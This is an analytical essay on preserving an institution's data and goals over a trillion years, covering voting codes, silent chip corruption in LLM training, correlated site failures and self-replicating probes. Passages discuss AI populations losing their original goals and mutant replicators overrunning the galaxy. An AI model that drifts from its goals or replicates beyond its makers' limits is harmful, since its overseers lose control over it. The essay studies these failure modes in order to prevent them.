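The recursion assumes that the three inputs to every vote are independent, but in a small memory they soon become correlated. Suppose three circuits each read the same three copies every day, and each rewrites one of them. If *f* is 1 in 1,000, two of the circuits will fail on the same day about once in 330,000 days. The next day, all three circuits will read a wrong majority and copy it. The memory therefore lasts about 900 years on average, whereas the recursion predicts an error rate of 0.1% forever.

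Von Neumann's solution, multiplexing, replaces each wire in a machine with a large bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. At each restoring stage, the wires are randomly reordered and many voting circuits each read three of them. The circuits' outputs form the next bundle. Reordering keeps wires with the wrong bit from repeatedly meeting in the same votes, so in a large bundle the fraction of wrong wires stays close to what the recursion predicts. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes the same procedure for whole calculations, in which several noisy copies run in parallel and regular correction keeps the errors manageable. According to *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016), random rewiring at every stage is impractical and needs long wires.

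A simpler arrangement would work for one stored bit, with thirteen copies and thirteen circuits. Each circuit reads all the copies and rewrites one to match the majority. If each circuit fails on one day in a thousand, the bit is lost only when seven fail on the same day, which has a probability of C(13, 7) × 0.001⁷, or 1.7 in 10¹⁸. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing the bit is about 0.06%. A petabyte would need 27 copies of each bit. Faulty voting therefore increases the memory needed but doesn't make it impossible to preserve the data, as long as the faults are independent.

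The computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger objected to this last assumption. *A Phase Transition and Stochastic Domination in Pippenger's Probabilistic Failure Model* uses his model, in which gates need not fail independently or at the same rate. Each gate's chance of failing only has to stay below a fixed limit, whatever has happened to the gates before it. The model allows mild dependence between failures, but not a software update that breaks every circuit at once, because once the first circuit has failed, the others are almost certain to fail too.

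### Memories made entirely of faulty parts

A vote among 27 copies needs a bigger circuit than a vote among three, and a bigger circuit has more parts that can fail. Taylor, and later Kuznetsov, avoided this problem with low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks, however long the code is. The equipment needed to repair one bit therefore stays the same size as the memory grows.

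In each repair cycle, every check computes, for each of its bits, the value that would satisfy the check given the other bits. Each bit is then set to the majority of the values computed for it. *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* proves that a version of this scheme works even if the storage cells, the checking gates and the voting gates can all fail.

The proof tracks the fraction of wrong bits from one repair cycle to the next. Suppose that whenever this fraction is below some limit *L*, a perfect repair cycle would remove at least a fraction *c* of the wrong bits. Faulty parts add new errors in each cycle. If the new errors affect less than *cL* of the bits, the total after the cycle is less than *L*(1 − *c*) + *cL* = *L*, so it stays below the limit. This holds even if the new errors fall in the worst possible places, so the result is stronger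 than one that assumes independent faults. But if a single event causes errors in more than *cL* of the bits in one cycle, the guarantee no longer holds.

Some of the stored bits will be wrong at any given time. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2025) explains that enough information survives for a perfect decoder to recover the original. An institution has no perfect decoder, so it would have to read important data several times on different machines.

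Taylor proved that a fixed amount of redundancy is enough, but the proof doesn't give the amount, and *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* still listed finding it as an open problem in 2008.

Taylor also analyzed parts that break permanently, which is closer to what happens in a data center. The memory still works if someone replaces the broken parts with working ones at regular intervals.

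### How often to repair

If every repair cycle carries some risk, daily repair may be too frequent. Let *t* be the number of days between cycles, and let each bit have *N* = 2*k* + 1 copies, each of which flips with probability λ per day. By the earlier formula, the vote on one bit fails with a probability of about C(*N*, *k*+1) × (λ*t*)^(*k*+1). For *B* bits, the risk per day is therefore about *At*^*k*, where *A* = *B* × C(*N*, *k*+1) × λ^(*k*+1).

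Now let *r* be the chance that a repair cycle itself ruins the data, perhaps because a faulty program writes the wrong value to most of the copies. Cycles happen once every *t* days, so this adds *r*/*t* to the daily risk. The total hazard rate is

*h* = *At*^*k* + *r*/*t*.

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The minimum is where the derivative, *kAt*^(*k*−1) − *r*/*t*², equals zero:

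*t*^(*k*+1) = *r*/(*kA*).

At that interval, faulty repairs cause *k* times as much risk as accumulated flips.

Nobody has measured *r* for a machine like this. Suppose for illustration that it is 1 in 10¹⁵ for a cycle that covers the whole petabyte. At Finnveden's flip rate, the results for a trillion years are:

| Copies of each bit | Best repair interval | Chance of failure at that interval | Chance of failure with daily repair |
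|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 days | 36% | 37% |
| 7 | 13 months | 0.12% | 31% |
| 9 | 35 years | 0.004% | 31% |

With daily repair, going from seven copies to nine barely reduces the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the repairs. The extra copies help only if the institution also repairs less often. With nine copies and repairs every 138 years, *r* could be as high as 1 in 10¹² and the total risk would still be just under 1%.

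Ordinary hardware can't go that long between repairs, because hard drives and tapes wear out within decades and λ rises as they age. A durable medium such as glass could make the longer intervals possible, so the best design may combine durable media with regular but infrequent rewriting.

Lost sites need a separate repair schedule because Finnveden's calculation depends on replacing a lost copy within a day, and waiting 13 months would be disastrous. An institution could check every site daily but rewrite individual bits only when errors approach the limit of what the code can correct. Such checks find real damage. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study in which the storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months. The study recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches, including 30,000 that the disk controllers had missed and only scrubbing revealed.

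### Processors that compute wrongly without warning

Most software is written as if a broken processor will crash, but sometimes the processor keeps running and produces wrong results with no sign of trouble. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and two papers drew wide attention to it in 2021. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported that Facebook had found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One processor core correctly computed 1.1⁵² as 142 after rounding down, but gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of 156. A program that used such results to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out of a database. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), from Google, called such cores "mercurial" and warned that small changes to a program could greatly change how often they fail.

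Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips at Google silently corrupt data. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. A typical faulty processor gave a wrong output about once in every 51 days of checking, and a typical faulty AI chip about once in every 45 days.

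Those rates are far below the 1/6 limit, even for chips already known to be bad. What matters more for the voting argument is that the same chips fail repeatedly. Running a calculation three times on one faulty chip doesn't provide three independent votes, so the copies have to run on different chips, and preferably on different ones each time. (Chips from one production batch may also share a defect, which is a matter for the next part of the argument about independence.)

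Data corruption often goes unnoticed in AI training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google expected an event every week or two while training Gemini. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes such events as regular at this scale.

Ma and colleagues also trained identical models on fifteen faulty machines and on healthy ones, using software that made every healthy machine produce the same result. During initial training, the models' overall error stayed similar, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones. In some fine-tuning runs, the error suddenly jumped, and a few models were ruined. An institution that trained its AI on a faulty machine could end up with weights nobody intended, and an error-correcting code applied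 afterwards would preserve them.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published the most detailed figures. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 million hours of monitored work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. It reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. The monitoring slowed training by only 0.86%.

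One of the faults was in memory, where a stored number changed by a single bit between being saved and being read back, and the memory's error-correcting code didn't react. In most other cases the fault was in the arithmetic, which such codes don't protect. Simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) suggest that arithmetic faults also look different from random decay, because most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. A code that repairs up to four independent flips per block could fail if one bad calculation changes more than four bits in the same block.

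Testing the chips before use would not solve the problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year later. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked normal. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time, so the fault rate of repair equipment is not constant.

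### Energy, spare parts and factories

The faulty-memory theorems assume a steady supply of good parts. If a drive lasts ten years, a trillion years will require a hundred billion generations of drives, plus the processors that check them and the factories that make both. The institution can store the designs for all this equipment in the same protected form as its goals, but a design is useful only while some working factory can build from it.

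The factories must also be able to tell good parts from defective ones. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, at least ten times what the industry expects. New designs also bring new problems. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that silent corruption was among the faults engineers had to resolve when Meta began training AI on a second company's GPUs. Keeping one design forever would avoid new problems of this kind, but any flaw in that design would be permanent and present at every site.

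Finding enough energy is less of a problem than staying near a source of it. The smallest stars can shine for trillions of years, but the Sun cannot, so the system would have to move or spread to other stars long before the trillion years are over.

An interruption in supply is dangerous because it affects every site. If the factories stopped for longer than the drives last, all the copies would wear out at around the same time, no matter how many there were or how far apart. To meet the 1% failure budget, the chance of such a stoppage would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁴ per year. Glass would give the institution 10,000 years to rebuild its factories instead of ten, provided that people were still there to do it and knew how to read the glass.

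## Extending the calculation to copies that make further copies

An institution that outlives the Sun has to move to other stars. It could spread using few of its own resources by sending out machines that build more machines from local materials, each with its own copy of the goals. These machines' goals are harder to protect than an archive. A wrong copy in an archive does nothing before the next repair cycle, when a majority vote among the copies corrects it. A machine with a wrong copy may be light-years from the nearest correct one, and in the meantime it builds more machines with the same error.

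The danger is greatest when the error speeds up reproduction. Suppose one machine in 100 billion drops a duty that slows its reproduction, and so leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the others. If its line survives the first few generations, its descendants will outnumber the rest after about 2,500 generations.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied populations of tiny language models that had each learned to output the program that would build and train its successor. Mistakes in that output acted as mutations. In one experiment, the models that needed the least computation to train had the best chance of becoming parents. A mutant with damaged settings, which barely trained its model at all, took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. When Hintze instead gave every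 model the same amount of computation to divide between training and offspring, selection favored accurate copiers, and the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

### A budget for every copying

Suppose the data are *L* bits long and the machines copy them *M* times in all. If each bit has a residual error *r* per copying, the expected number of wrong bits is *L* × *M* × *r*. To keep the total risk below 1%, *r* must stay below

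0.01 ÷ (*L* × *M*).

*M* counts every copying in the population, not the number of generations. A population that doubles every generation reaches 100 billion machines in 37 generations, so each machine has at most 37 copyings in its ancestry. But an error in any of the 100 billion copyings could start a line of faulty machines.

A figure of 100 billion copyings is reasonable because Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about one copying per star. For a petabyte, *L* is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the allowed error is 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 10¹¹), or about 1.25 in 10²⁹ per bit per copying.

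No single transfer is that accurate. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on self-replicating machines for the Moon, puts the error rate that space systems routinely achieve at 1 in 10⁹ per bit. At that rate, a copied petabyte would contain eight million wrong bits. But the parent can send each bit several times, and the new machine can take a majority vote. Five transfers reduce the error rate to about 1 in 10²⁶ per bit, which is still too high. Seven reduce it to 3.5 in 10³⁵, which is well within the error budget.

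A checksum, a short string of bits computed from the data, can detect bad copies with little extra storage. It almost always changes if the data change. Random damage escapes a good checksum of *b* bits with a probability of about 2^(−*b*). The limit is one undetected bad copy in 10¹³ copyings, so 44 bits are enough, even if every first attempt is wrong. In practice, an error-correcting code would repair most of the damage first, and the machine would discard and repeat any copy that still failed the check.

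Machines wear out, so they must be replaced even after they have filled the galaxy. If each one lasts a thousand years, a population of 100 billion makes 10²⁰ copies in a trillion years. The allowed error falls by a factor of a billion, to 1.25 in 10³⁸. Transferring each bit nine times would meet that target, as would a 74-bit checksum.

The data must also survive between copyings in 100 billion machines instead of one. At Finnveden's flip rate, with daily repair and seven copies of each bit in every machine, the chance of an error somewhere within a trillion years is about 40%. With nine copies, it is about 3 in 10¹¹. Protecting a whole population therefore takes little extra redundancy, provided that errors are independent and the checking equipment works.

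### Eigen's error threshold

Biologists have a much looser condition for keeping information intact. In 1971 Manfred Eigen asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before copying errors destroyed its sequence. Let μ be the chance of miscopying each letter and *L* the number of letters. Let *s* be the original's reproductive advantage, meaning the number of offspring it leaves for each one left by an average competitor. A fraction (1 − μ)^*L* of its offspring are perfect copies, so the original holds its place only if *s*(1 − μ)^*L* is greater than 1. When μ is small, this simplifies to

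μ*L* < ln *s*.

*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) applies this to early life. Without proofreading, molecules miscopy between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 letters, which limits their length to about 100 to 1,000 letters.

Eigen's threshold is about 9 in 10¹⁷ per bit for a petabyte and an original that reproduces twice as fast as its competitors. The budget for 100 billion copyings is seven trillion times stricter. The gap widens as the population grows, because the threshold doesn't depend on *M*.

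The threshold is looser because it allows for mutants. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) describes the population below the threshold as a cloud of mutants around the original. Suppose *s* is 2 and μ*L* is 0.5, safely under the limit of 0.69. In Eigen's simplest model, only 21% of the population then carries the original sequence. The mutants never disappear because copying creates them as fast as selection removes them.

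Above the threshold, the original type disappears. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, stress that this differs from extinction, since the population can survive without the type that selection used to favor. A population of AI systems could likewise flourish after losing the goals of its first members.

Eigen's condition also assumes that the original reproduces fastest. If a goal takes up its owner's time or materials, any mutant that lacks it has an advantage, and selection works against the original at any error rate. Selection does not act on a goal that has no effect on reproduction. Hintze tested something similar by giving a line of models 100 facts to carry, such as the capital of France, while selecting only for efficient and accurate copying. After 300 steps the models still reproduced, but 26 of the facts had mutated and the line answered only 84 of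 the 100 questions correctly.

Selection can also favor exact copying. In another of Hintze's experiments, the models copied and mutated their own weights. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but in 12, a mutation disabled the mutating step, and the models copied themselves exactly from then on. This prevented further changes but didn't undo earlier mutations. An institution would therefore need exact copying from the start, because it couldn't rely on selection to produce it in time.

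### The debate over self-replicating space probes

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes. The probes would fill it within a few hundred million years, and nobody has seen one, which suggested to him that no such civilization exists. Some readers of *Physics Today* objected. One concern in Science Frontiers' digest of their letters was that radiation might alter the probes' programs and change their objectives.

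In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a cautious civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might attack its makers or escape the limits on its reproduction. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports Sagan and Newman's estimate that runaway probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations and number about 10⁴⁷.

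Wiley answers that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can design a probe so that any mutated offspring fails to start. He thinks a simple checksum might be enough, and notes that computers already refresh enormous numbers of leaky memory cells with hardly any uncorrected errors. Shulman argued in 2012 that comparing copies makes digital mutation far rarer than biological mutation, which supports the same conclusion. For random errors, the arithmetic supports them. Even for 10⁴⁷ copyings, a 163-bit checksum would keep the chance of an undetected bad copy below 1%.

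Wiley's other argument is less convincing. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copyings needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. He infers that even with safeguards no better than biology's, the probes would face about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. But this holds only for a single sweep through the galaxy. The 10²⁰ copyings of a trillion-year population equal the cell divisions in 10,000 human lives. Thousands of people in a group that size would get cancer, so the probes would have to be much more reliable than cells.

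*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) models what would happen if a predatory mutant got through. In an earlier model, the mutants could feed only on the original probes, so they starved when their prey ran short and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. In the 2022 model, the mutants can also mine ordinary materials. The originals then die out and the mutants take over the galaxy, even if the mutation happens only once. This changes little for the puzzle of the missing probes, because the galaxy still fills up with probes, but it would be a total failure for an institution trying to preserve its goals.

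Chen and colleagues advise against a program that shuts down badly mutated probes. They fear that linking self-recognition to foraging could produce mutants that eat only the originals, which would slow the growth of the whole population. That advice suits a designer who wants as many probes as possible, even if they mutate, but a designer who wants to preserve the probes' goals should prefer mutants that can't reproduce.

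Another proposed safeguard is a counter that stops reproduction after a set number of generations, much as most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, finds that such counters are vulnerable to runaway growth like that of cancer. They also conflict with the aim of lasting a trillion years. If each machine lasted a thousand years, 50 generations would last only about 50,000 years.

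Ellery and Eiben rely mainly on layers of error correction, backed by control over scarce materials. They aim for an error rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ per bit in a population of up to a million machines. With one copying per machine, this rate would keep the total risk of an error below 1% only for designs smaller than about 1.25 megabytes. They accept that their codes may slow evolution rather than halt it.

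### Kowald's model of manufacturing errors

All these safeguards protect data. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes how probes could fail "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. A probe's tools cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so the tools they make are slightly worse, and those tools build the next probe.

The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, contain proteins, so they help to make new ribosomes. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists worked out that if ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. Otherwise, the cell undergoes an error catastrophe, in which each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

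For probes, Kowald uses a deliberately simple model. After *n* generations a probe works at a fraction

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

of its original quality, where *q* is less than 1. The time it needs to build a copy is

*T*(*n*) = *k* ÷ (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *S*_d is the quality at which reproduction stops and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality (*q* = 0.95), that reproduction stops at 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Stars are five light-years apart, and each trip takes another 500 years.

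Quality falls below 10% after 45 generations, so the probes cannot spread further than 225 light-years. They slow down long before they reach that limit. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. By generation 44, building a single copy takes about 91,000 years. Without the decline, the probes would cover the 225 light-years in 45,000 years.

The collapse follows from the assumption that every generation loses a fixed share of its quality and never regains any. If *q* were 0.999 instead of 0.95, the collapse would still happen, after about 2,300 generations. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that avoids an error catastrophe, as cells do, but claims that nobody would want to. He assumes that the makers have limited resources and live for a few thousand years at most. They would therefore care most about nearby stars and choose copying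 that is fast and uses few resources over accuracy that only distant generations would need.

### Building from a blueprint with checked tools

Kowald's probes already build from a stored blueprint, so protecting the blueprint isn't enough. What matters is how much of a parent's inaccuracy reaches its offspring. Let *e* be the parent's manufacturing error, *a* the fraction of it that the offspring inherits, and *b* the new error added in each generation. The offspring's error is then

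*e*′ = *ae* + *b*.

The error grows forever if each generation inherits all of its parent's error (*a* = 1), but it settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *a*) if *a* is less than 1. For example, if each generation adds an error of 1% and inherits half of its parent's, the error never exceeds 2%. Checking the tools can therefore prevent the collapse even if they remain imperfect, as long as the machines still work at the level where the error settles.

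Measurement lowers *a*. A lathe that cuts every part 0.1 millimetres too thick will pass on that error unless the machine measures the part and cuts it again. The accuracy of the finished part then depends mainly on the gauge. But if each machine copies its gauge from its parent's, errors can build up in the gauges. Something similar happened to the kilogram, which a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined until 2019. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms.

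Modern standards avoid the problem by using constants of nature. A second is a fixed number of oscillations of the radiation from a caesium atom, and a metre is the distance light travels in a fixed fraction of a second. Caesium atoms are the same everywhere, so a machine near another star could build a caesium clock from written instructions and recover the same units. The standard would be passed on as text, which an error-correcting code can protect.

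Some tools can produce parts more accurate than themselves. Machinists make flat surfaces by grinding three rough plates against one another in alternating pairs. Two plates could fit together with one bulging and the other hollow, but all three can fit one another only if they are flat.

Ellery (2025) replies to Kowald with both error-correcting codes and precision measurement. Only the measurement addresses Kowald's model, because the blueprint in that model never changes. The blog post *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes digital errors, which require codes, from physical errors, which require measurement, feedback and testing.

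Testing has limits, as Zheng and colleagues found with faulty GPUs. A hidden fault is less dangerous if it stays in one machine, because the next machine is built from the blueprint. It is more dangerous if it makes the same fault likely in the machines that machine builds, as when a processor miscalculates while making other processors. To catch such faults, an institution could have each new machine build sample parts and have machines from other lines of descent measure them.

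This is a good answer to Kowald's model, at least for an institution willing to devote resources to the checks. His argument that nobody would do so is also weaker here, because an institution run by AI systems that don't age could care about the ten-thousandth generation as much as the first. But checking takes time and equipment, and a rival population that did less of it could reach empty star systems first.

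## Testing whether the copies fail independently

Most of the small probabilities so far came from multiplying the chances of separate failures, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In the three-computer example, one faulty update cancelled most of the benefit of extra copies, and the effect is much larger over a trillion years.

### What one shared cause does to the calculation

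Let *b* be the fraction of site failures that come from events hitting every site at once. Safety engineers call it the beta factor. With Finnveden's rate of 0.001 failures per site per day and *N* sites, the chance of losing every copy on a given day is approximately

0.001*b* + 0.001^*N*.

Each added site makes the second term a thousand times smaller. The first term doesn't contain *N*, so adding sites does nothing to it. A trillion years is 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days, and a failure budget of 1% therefore requires

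*b* < 0.01 ÷ (0.001 × 3.65 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Events that destroy every site would have to occur less than once in 100 trillion years, which is about 7,000 times the present age of the universe. For shorter periods the limit is looser:

| Period | Sites needed if all failures are independent | Largest tolerable *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3 | 3 in 10⁴ |
| A million years | 4 | 3 in 10⁸ |
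| A billion years | 5 | 3 in 10¹¹ |
| A trillion years | 6 | 3 in 10¹⁴ |

If failures are independent, extending the storage period from a billion years to a trillion requires one more site. The same extension makes the tolerable share of failures common to all sites a thousand times smaller, and extra storage can't compensate for that.

Engineers often assume in industrial safety calculations that *b* is between 1% and 10%. At 1%, a single event would destroy every copy about once every 270 years, however many copies there were. Those values are for redundant equipment in a single plant, and sites on different continents should have a far lower *b*. For the copies to last a trillion years, *b* would have to be more than 300 billion times smaller than 1%.

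Many shared causes raise the risk at every site but may not destroy them all. Suppose that on one day in 10,000, perhaps during a war, each site has a 50% chance of failing. Only about 5% of all site failures would happen on such days. Extra copies still help, but each one only halves the risk of losing every copy on such a day, so the institution would need 42 sites instead of six.

### Errors that cluster inside data centers

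Flipped bits cluster in real machines, although the majority-vote calculation treats them as random. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (*DRAM Errors in the Wild*, 2009) counted memory errors in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. About 8% of memory modules had at least one correctable error per year. Among the modules with errors, the worst 20% produced more than 94% of the total. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times as likely as an error-free module to have another that month, and errors were still correlated after seven months. The researchers infer that damaged hardware, such as a memory cell stuck at one value, probably caused most of the errors, because cosmic rays and other passing disturbances would have produced a more random pattern.

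The average rate was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation per megabit, roughly 40 to 110 times the rate Finnveden used. Seven copies could correct errors at that rate for a trillion years if the errors were independent.

The harm from clustered errors depends on whether the copies share a module. Suppose one module in 100 has 100 times the average error rate and the others have no errors. If all five copies of a bit are in the same module, the chance that three flip on the same day rises by a factor of 0.01 × 100³, or 10,000. The expected number of errors in a petabyte over a trillion years then rises from 0.1 to about 1,000. If the copies are in five modules chosen at random, the factor is (0.01 × 100)³, which is 1, so the clustering does no harm. The institution would still have to replace the bad modules, because rewriting a stuck cell doesn't fix it.

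Separate modules can share a power supply, a network switch or an upgrade. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), Ford, Labelle and colleagues followed tens of Google storage systems for a year, each with 1,000 to 7,000 servers. They counted failures as a burst if each server failed within two minutes of the one before. Bursts of two or more servers accounted for 37% of all failures, while an unrelated failure had an 8% chance of landing in a burst by coincidence. Some bursts were sudden, as after a power cut. In others, servers failed at regular intervals as operators restarted or upgraded them in turn.

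Ford and colleagues then modeled how long a piece of data would stay available, on average, before all the servers holding it were out of action together. Converted from days to years, their results for copies in a single storage system are:

| Copies | Mean time with the measured correlations | Mean time if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years |
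| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years |

With five copies, assuming independence makes the estimated time to an outage nearly four million times too long. Each added copy still helps, but it multiplies that time by 17 to 46 instead of by 2,000 or more. Most outages end with the data intact, so permanent losses would be rarer. But the same correlations also make permanent loss more likely, because it requires every copy to fail before repair.

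Fast repair helps less when failures are correlated, because a burst of failures can take out too many copies at once and make the data unavailable before repair can begin. For one code that splits data into six pieces and adds three more, cutting repair time by 10% would reduce unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. With the measured correlations, a 90% cut reduced it by only 6%.

### Fires, wars and bankruptcies

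Google Research's *Where does my data live?* says that storing data across several data centers reduces unavailability "by many orders of magnitude". In the model of Ford and colleagues, two copies in each of two data centers last 77 times as long as four copies in one. But the model assumes, rather than tests, that data centers fail independently, with no shared power plant or network link. The evidence about whether they do comes mostly from accidents.

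On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded in a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were replacing part of the backup power supply. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reported that it affected 647 systems and destroyed 96. One of those destroyed, G-Drive, held 858 terabytes of officials' work files, nearly as much as the petabyte in Finnveden's example. G-Drive was allegedly too big to back up. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that the government judged the files difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup.

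A second copy in another city would have saved the files, but the fire shows that an institution can be wrong about how many copies it has. Officials had claimed daily backups for more than 60% of systems, but Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 destroyed systems had a disaster recovery system for its servers. Errors in backup records put every file that depends on those records at risk.

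A single war can destroy several sites. Amazon's cloud business divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep copies in more than one. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged its sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and more attacks followed in April and July, according to Monitor's *Amazon nepovratno izgubil podatke strank* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that Amazon cannot restore data held only in one Emirati zone or only in Bahrain, though Monitor describes only the Emirati loss as permanent. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services were designed to withstand. Yandex Cloud, in Russia, also permanently lost customer data after Ukrainian strikes, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine Strikes Cause Permanent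 Data Loss at Russia's Yandex Cloud* (2026).

Copies in different zones protect against a fire or a power cut, but an attacker can choose to hit all the zones. Finnveden's calculation also requires a lost site to be replaced within a day, which is harder during a war. Amazon spent half a year trying to restore its customers' data.

A shared cause can make every copy inaccessible without damaging any of them. An American public broadcaster lost access to 50 terabytes of data, covering 70 years of television, when its storage vendor went out of business. Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data* says that the station sued the data center hosting the archive to make sure it was preserved. Keeping copies in ten cities would not have prevented the loss of access if the same vendor had managed them all.

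Distance protects copies in different star systems from most natural disasters, since a fire or an asteroid in one system does not affect another. Finnveden and colleagues consider disruptions of the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip" that would tear matter apart, but know of none that standard cosmology predicts. For copies spread among stars, the more worrying shared causes of failure are those that the institution builds into its equipment or sends out itself.

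### Hardware, commands and software that the copies share

Equipment from one production run can share a defect. In 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that a fault in the built-in software of some of its solid-state drives would make them fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. That number is 2¹⁵, a typical point for a counter to overflow. Drives switched on together would fail at almost the same time, and their data would be unrecoverable. Comparing copies would give no warning, because every bit would be correct until the drives stopped working.

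A similar flaw could take far longer to cause a failure in a design that seems to have ample room today. Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since 1970. The older 32-bit count runs out in 2038, and the 64-bit count that replaces it runs out after about 292 billion years. A trillion-year archive that kept the 64-bit count would reach the limit less than a third of the way through, at every site in the same second. This particular flaw is easy to fix because people know about it.

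Operators can also damage all the copies with one mistake. In 2023, Google staff left a setting blank while preparing a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. A year later, Google's systems automatically deleted the cloud, including the duplicates UniSuper kept in case one location failed. Backups that the fund kept with another company helped it recover.

Automatic updates can spread a mistake even faster. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Most of the computers' data survived, but an update with the same reach could have overwritten their files.

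### Whether large failures are rare, noticeable and local

Finnveden and colleagues reply that large failures are rare, noticeable and local, so the institution can replace damaged sites one at a time unless destruction is "synchronized across the world". They add that the institution can design its systems to flag anything suspicious.

The Daejeon fire fits this account, but the other cases fit it less well. The CrowdStrike failure was noticeable but not local, because the update system synchronized the failure across machines. The faulty drives and the blank setting at Google gave no sign of trouble for months or years.

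Dormant faults matter even if they are independent. Suppose that sites fail at Finnveden's rate but the failures go unnoticed until an annual inspection. By then, each site has a 31% chance of having lost its data, and the chance that all six have lost it is 0.08%. The archive would last about 1,200 years on average, whereas immediate detection and repair would give it a better than 99.9% chance of lasting a trillion years. Using their own model, Baker and colleagues (2005) similarly conclude in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that the most important measures are detecting dormant faults quickly, automating repair to make it faster and cheaper, and making the copies more independent.

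Regular inspection catches data that is already corrupted, but it is less useful against a flaw that has not yet caused damage, like the one in the drives. To find such a flaw, someone has to examine the design or run a test unit ahead of the rest. A drive switched on four years before the others would have revealed the problem in time.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that AI systems that share the institution's goals would sometimes err but would never choose actions designed to destroy it. Because the institution is so redundant, they think accidents alone would be exceptionally unlikely to bring it down. They give one exception, a physics experiment that accidentally sets off a collapse of the vacuum, but think such cases are few and easy to avoid. Their argument works for accidents that affect one site, but a loyal system that sends updates to every site could destroy all the copies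 with an ordinary mistake.

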